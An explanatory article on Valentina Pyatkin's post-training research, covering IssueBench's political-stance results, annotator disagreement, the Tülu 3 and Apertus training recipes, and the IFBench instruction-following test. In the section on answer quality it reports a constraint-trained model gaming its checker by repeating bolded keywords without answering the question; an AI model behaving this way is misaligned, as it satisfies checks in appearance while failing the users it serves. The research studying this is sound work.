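*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026), which Pyatkin also co-authored, tests models on what people actually ask them to write. The researchers started with 1.77 million opening prompts from real conversations, grouped the political ones by subject and extracted 212 issues, from AI regulation to the Yugoslav Wars. They made 3,916 templates from the prompts that asked for help with writing, replacing the subject with a blank and keeping the users' spelling, as in "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". Combining the templates with a neutral, a positive and a negative version of each issue gives about 2.5 million prompts.

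The team ran a quarter of these on ten models in late 2024 and mid-2025. Another model then rated each text on a five-point scale from entirely favorable to entirely unfavorable. It sometimes confused "entirely" with "mostly", but almost never mistook support for opposition.

On more than 70% of the neutrally worded issues, each model took one stance in at least half of its texts. Sometimes that stance was neutral, as on abortion, or one that few people would dispute, such as opposition to domestic violence. But GPT-4o-mini also consistently favored gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, issues that divide Americans. Users could usually steer the models. GPT-4o-mini took the requested side on 79% of issues when the issue was worded positively and 93% when it was worded negatively, though it often added a point for the other side. The stronger a model's default stance, the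 harder it was to get it to argue the opposite.

The models were also very similar to one another. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence between any two models was at most 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. They differed most clearly on two Chinese issues, internet restrictions and the political system, where the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek wrote more favorably or neutrally than the others.

For 20 issues, the researchers could compare the models with American voters who had answered questions on the website iSideWith. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of these issues. On a scale from −1 for full opposition to 1 for full support, their average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split, while all the models leaned clearly against it. The site's visitors choose to take part and the 20 issues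 are not a representative sample, so the result is weaker evidence about American politics in general than about these particular questions. The comparison also doesn't show whether the lean comes from pretraining or post-training.

These findings are compatible with the earlier paper's warning that a single questionnaire gives unstable results. A thousand realistic prompts per issue can still reveal a stable tendency in one kind of task.

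### Missing context or different values?

In her California talk, Pyatkin traced differences between annotators to underspecification, meaning that requests leave out relevant details. On this view, two annotators may disagree because they imagined different users. At Stony Brook, she added that "more consequential outputs demand more context" and proposed that models ask clarifying questions to get it.

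The rival view is that people would still disagree if they knew everything about the request. Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Disagrees*, argue that disagreement over subjective content reflects real differences in perspective, which come from people's identities and experiences. They built a model that learns how much each demographic characteristic matters for predicting annotators' judgments. Pyatkin partly agrees. In *The Limits of Preferences*, a July 2025 workshop talk, she attributed much of the disagreement to "pluralistic viewpoints, rather than annotation error".

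The causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues counted partly support each side. Underspecification in the strict sense explains only about a fifth of the divided pairs. Her case is much stronger if it also covers length, format and technical level, all of which a user could have specified. It is weaker for taste, and weaker still for refusals. One MultiPref prompt, for example, asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and more detail about the pet would probably not settle a disagreement over whether the model should answer. How often people disagree over refusals depends on the prompts. Such disagreements are far more common in MultiPref, which includes some prompts from a collection designed to test harmful requests, than in HelpSteer2.

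The voter data support the rival view more clearly, since Democrats and Republicans gave very different answers to the same questions. Even there, some of the disagreement could come from missing detail. For example, two people asked about the death penalty may be thinking of different crimes.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by supplying the missing context and asking the same annotators to judge again, but none of these studies did that. ClarifyDelphi's evaluation came close, but it tested whether new facts could change one person's judgment, not whether they would reduce disagreement between two people.

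A model can handle many requests without determining which explanation is right. If people want different things from a poem, for example, it can ask the user what they want, whether the difference is one of taste or of circumstances. Asking helps less when an answer could harm someone else, because the user's view doesn't settle whether the model should comply. Asking also has a practical drawback for developers, since the judge models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave lower scores to answers that asked for clarification.

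## What has she contributed to training open language models?

Reward models and judges are parts of post-training, and Pyatkin has helped to build several complete post-training processes in public. This was unusual when one of them, Tülu 3, came out in November 2024. According to *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), none of the 50 top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, had released its post-training data.

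### The Tülu 3 recipe

Pyatkin was third author on the 2023 Tülu 2 paper and one of the seven core contributors to Tülu 3. Tülu 2 did well in chat but was weak at mathematics and at following exact instructions, and Tülu 3 focused on those skills. The team started from the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's pretrained model.

The researchers first gathered about 23 million candidate prompts, nearly 22 million of them from a single mathematics collection, and used about 939,000 for SFT. Where public collections had too few prompts, they had GPT-4o write new ones. A model that writes thousands of problems tends to repeat itself, so each time they gave it a short description of a different imaginary person, drawn from a set of about 250,000, and asked for a problem to suit that person. They removed prompts that overlapped with their tests. They also left out ShareGPT,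 a popular collection of chatbot conversations, because the users had never agreed to let their conversations be used in training.

After SFT, the team built preference data. Four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the "chosen" one, and the program picked the "rejected" one at random from those with lower averages. Including the Tülu model's own answers improved the results, and so did adding new prompts, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not. The method is cheap, but because it uses only one judge, it can't record the disagreement between people that Pyatkin was studying at the same time.

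The third step was DPO, which maximizes the average of this quantity over all the pairs:

log σ( β log [π_θ(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage. β is a constant that sets how strongly a change in probability counts, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, but an answer's score is now β times the log of the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

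If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, their scores with β = 1 are 0.69 and −0.69, and the formula predicts an 80% chance that the judge prefers the chosen answer. Before training it predicts 50%, because the two copies are identical. To counter the tendency of people and judge models to favor long answers, Lambert and colleagues also divided each log by the answer's length in tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads and writes.

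The last stage was RLVR, a name the paper introduced. The model writes its own answers, and training maximizes the average of

v(x, y) − β KL( π_θ(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x) )

where v(x, y) is a fixed positive reward if answer y passes the check and 0 if it fails. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and β now sets the size of the penalty for moving. ClarifyDelphi's training used a similar penalty, but there the reward came from another model's judgment.

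| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 8B model | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Average, 70B model | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Average, 405B model (slightly different tests) | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), 8B | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval), 8B | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Safety, 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

DPO accounts for most of the average gain. RLVR helped mainly with the skills it targeted, most clearly in the largest model. That model's score on the harder MATH test fell from 63.4 to 59.9 with DPO, then rose to 67.3 with RLVR. The 8B model's safety scores fell at both stages. The 70B model had a higher average than Meta's own post-trained Llama (74.1) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (75.3). The 8B model beat Meta's version but not Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which averaged 66.5.

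Developers have since moved on from a single sequence of training stages. RLHF Book's *Q&A 3* describes a newer pattern in which they train specialist models in parallel, one for each field, and then train one student model to combine their skills.

### OLMo

Tülu 3 is open only from post-training onwards, because Meta has not published Llama's pretraining data. This is a problem for reinforcement learning research, because even meaningless rewards can appear to improve a model that has already seen the test questions in pretraining. With a fully open model, researchers can check whether the pretraining data contained those questions.

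OLMo 2 went through the same SFT, DPO and RLVR stages as Tülu 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the paper on OLMo 2's successor, lists Pyatkin as a contributor but not as part of the core group. The team released one version that reasons at length before answering, one that answers directly, and one that goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Training the first large reasoning version took about 56 days, only about nine of them for post-training, and would have cost about $2.75 million at rental prices.

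The extra openness helped the researchers behind *Represented but misread* (November 2026), which studies how post-training changes the way six pretrained models use what they represent internally. They could follow the change stage by stage in OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, because the developers had released a copy of the model after each stage. For the others, they could compare only the start and the end.

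### Following exact instructions

RLVR made a modest difference to Tülu 3's score on IFEval, a 2023 test with 25 kinds of checkable constraint, such as a word limit. By 2025 many leading models, including some very small ones, scored above 80% on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue that most models had overfitted to those 25 kinds. Developers commonly wrote training data from IFEval's list of constraints, as the Tülu 3 team had done.

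The paper, presented at NeurIPS 2025, introduces IFBench, a test with 58 other constraints. Language model users suggested some of them, and others were written to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. The researchers attached the constraints to 300 unpublished prompts from real users, and people checked that each constraint suited its prompt. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%.

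One constraint requires each sentence to have exactly N more words than the one before. Suppose N is 2 and the answer is "Soup warms people. Chop two carrots and onions. Simmer them gently for half an hour." A checker can split this into sentences and count 3, 5 and 7 words. Each count is 2 more than the last, so the answer passes. If the last sentence ended "for an hour", it would have 6 words and the answer would fail. Since the checker only counts words, it would also pass three sentences that repeat "soup" three, five and seven times.

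For training, the researchers wrote a separate set of 29 constraints with checking programs, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's. They attached up to six constraints to a prompt. The reward for an answer is

R = Σ v_i m_i w_i

where v_i is the result of checking constraint i, and m_i and w_i are a multiplier and a weight that the developer can set. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns to favor those that score above the group's average.

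This training raised the IFEval score of the 8B Tülu 3 DPO model from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. A Qwen 2.5 base model reached 53.7 on IFBench after training but became nearly useless for ordinary chat. Training with five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with fewer, even though IFBench prompts have at most two. Varying the numbers in the constraints also helped. For example, models trained only on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse when tested on limits below 20.

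That last result is good evidence of narrow learning. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores is weaker evidence, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints. One of them, using only words whose lengths are prime numbers, would be hard even for a model that had never seen IFEval.

Later scores make the case stronger. Ettinger and colleagues tested these models in December 2025:

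| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 Think 32B | 93.8 | 68.1 |
| K2-V2 70B | 85.3 | 57.7 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | 85.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 86.5 | 37.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 85.8 | 36.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.4 | 31.3 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 70.4 | 26.0 |

Five of the models score within about one point of each other on IFEval but differ by up to 26 points on IFBench, so a high IFEval score is weak evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar constraints. The comparison covers only models with downloadable weights, not the leading commercial ones.

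### The cost to answer quality

A model trained on a checker's feedback can fail at whatever the checker doesn't test. In one prompt from the paper, the question is how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and the answer must include certain keywords and highlight several sections. The trained model wrote the keywords in bold over and over without answering the question.

The problem also shows up in AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model. To reduce it, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model. An answer that satisfied at least some of the constraints gained 1 extra point if the reward model scored it above 7 and lost half a point otherwise. An answer that satisfied none of them got no bonus, even if it was well written.

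| 8B Tülu 3 model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained with checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained with checkers and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The reward model restored most of the lost quality, but most of the gain on IFBench disappeared. Some of that drop may be due to other differences between the runs, such as writing 8 answers per prompt instead of 16. Pyatkin and colleagues call the combination a good balance and recommend more work on mixing rewards, but on these figures they had not yet solved the trade-off between quality and IFBench performance.

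They also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts and constraints. On IFEval, GRPO scored 89.7 and DPO scored 79.7 when both started from the model already trained with DPO. The gap on IFBench was much smaller, at 30.6 to 29.3. The DPO pairs came from five other models, which may have put DPO at a disadvantage.

### Two bugs and the order of training

Pyatkin's April 2026 study of SFT followed by reinforcement learning is partly about how easily errors in training software go unnoticed. A large batch of examples often doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, so the program splits it into portions. The more serious of the two bugs was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, which left out some of these portions when users moved part of the computation to the CPU to save memory. Several other training programs that rely on DeepSpeed had the same fault.

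The second bug was in how a program called OpenRLHF averages errors over portions of unequal length. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens and a total error of 20, and another has 90 tokens and a total error of 90. The average over all 100 tokens is 110/100, or 1.1. If the program first averages each answer separately, it gets 2 and 1, which average to 1.5. Each token in the short answer then counts nine times as much as one in the long answer.

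The Tülu 3 team had found the same kind of bug in the popular Transformers library in 2024. They noticed it because their models did worse than ones trained with other software, and they fixed it by adding up the models' prediction errors instead of averaging them.

In the 2026 study, fixing DeepSpeed accounted for most of the improvement in the SFT scores. The full sequence's advantage in mathematics didn't depend on long training. With 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, its average fell by only 1.4 points and was still higher than that of every mixed method. The team estimated the computation for two of the mixed methods, and the shorter run used about half as much as the lower of the two. On Llama-3.1-8B, the full sequence averaged 43.7, compared with 21.5 for the best mixed method, although the mixed method's score came from a paper that formatted its prompts differently.

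The study doesn't rule out mixed training. Nobody had tried adding a mixed stage after properly working SFT, and one mixed method kept its lead outside mathematics. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (June 2026) offers a possible reason. It found that SFT usually weakens a model's general abilities, while reinforcement learning barely affects them. Its method runs the two side by side from the same weights and averages the results. This beat the standard sequence when a model had 32 attempts at each problem and needed only one correct answer, but with a single attempt it did worse than either SFT or reinforcement learning alone. The best way to combine the two may therefore depend on whether a developer wants a reliable first answer or a wide range of attempts.

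### Apertus

Pyatkin's work in Zurich applies several of these ideas to a public model. The Swiss partners released the first Apertus models in September 2025, after training them on text in more than 1,000 languages. They excluded text from websites whose owners had opted out, even if it predated the opt-out. Version 1.5, released on July 24, 2026, also accepts images and audio and has an optional mode in which it reasons before answering. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS that the project aims to provide trustworthy AI that organizations can build on, not to compete with the leading companies. The canton of Ticino already uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents.

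The technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), came out in October and lists Pyatkin among 23 members of the core team. Her influence is clearest in the team's use of IFTrain's constraints in both SFT and reinforcement learning, with 80,000 instruction-following prompts in the reinforcement learning stage. For the SFT examples, a judge model also checked that each answer made sense, which should catch empty answers that a counting program lets through.

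The team also generated 30,000 conversations to cover behavior that a program can't check. In each one, the user mentions a detail or preference early on and later relies on it without repeating it. The team used a judge model to keep only the conversations in which the assistant took this into account.

Xu and colleagues tried different stages on the 8B model, starting from the same SFT version. Multi-IF extends IFEval to longer conversations in several languages.

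| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| DPO on existing answers | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| DPO on the model's own new answers | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkers | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then DPO on new answers | 89.6 | 84.5 |

DPO did about as well on IFEval as training with the checkers when the model learned from its own answers. This suggests that DPO did poorly in the IFBench paper at least partly because it used other models' answers. However, both tests use familiar kinds of constraint, so the comparison doesn't show which method better prepares a model for new ones.

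Training on preferences after reinforcement learning with the checkers may protect answer quality better than mixing the two rewards. The 70B Apertus model scored 25.9 on AlpacaEval after reinforcement learning. A DPO stage then raised this to 59.4, while IFEval and Multi-IF stayed within a point of their earlier scores. However, the models and data are too different for a direct comparison with Pyatkin's earlier experiment.

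### Her research agenda

In the abstract for her 2026 ICLR talk, *Toward Verifiably Steerable Language Models*, Pyatkin presents post-training as the way to make models steerable, meaning they reliably do what a user specifies. She proposes using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to fix models' overfitting to a few kinds of constraint.

At Stony Brook, Pyatkin grouped this with her work on missing context and called the whole program responsible post-training. She listed its next goals as "critical AI evaluation, broader generalization, and expanding what models can reliably do". The IFBench paper gives a more concrete idea of the second goal. It covers only constraints that a program can check, and some of these look contrived. She and her co-authors want to extend reinforcement learning to the many requests that no simple program can verify.
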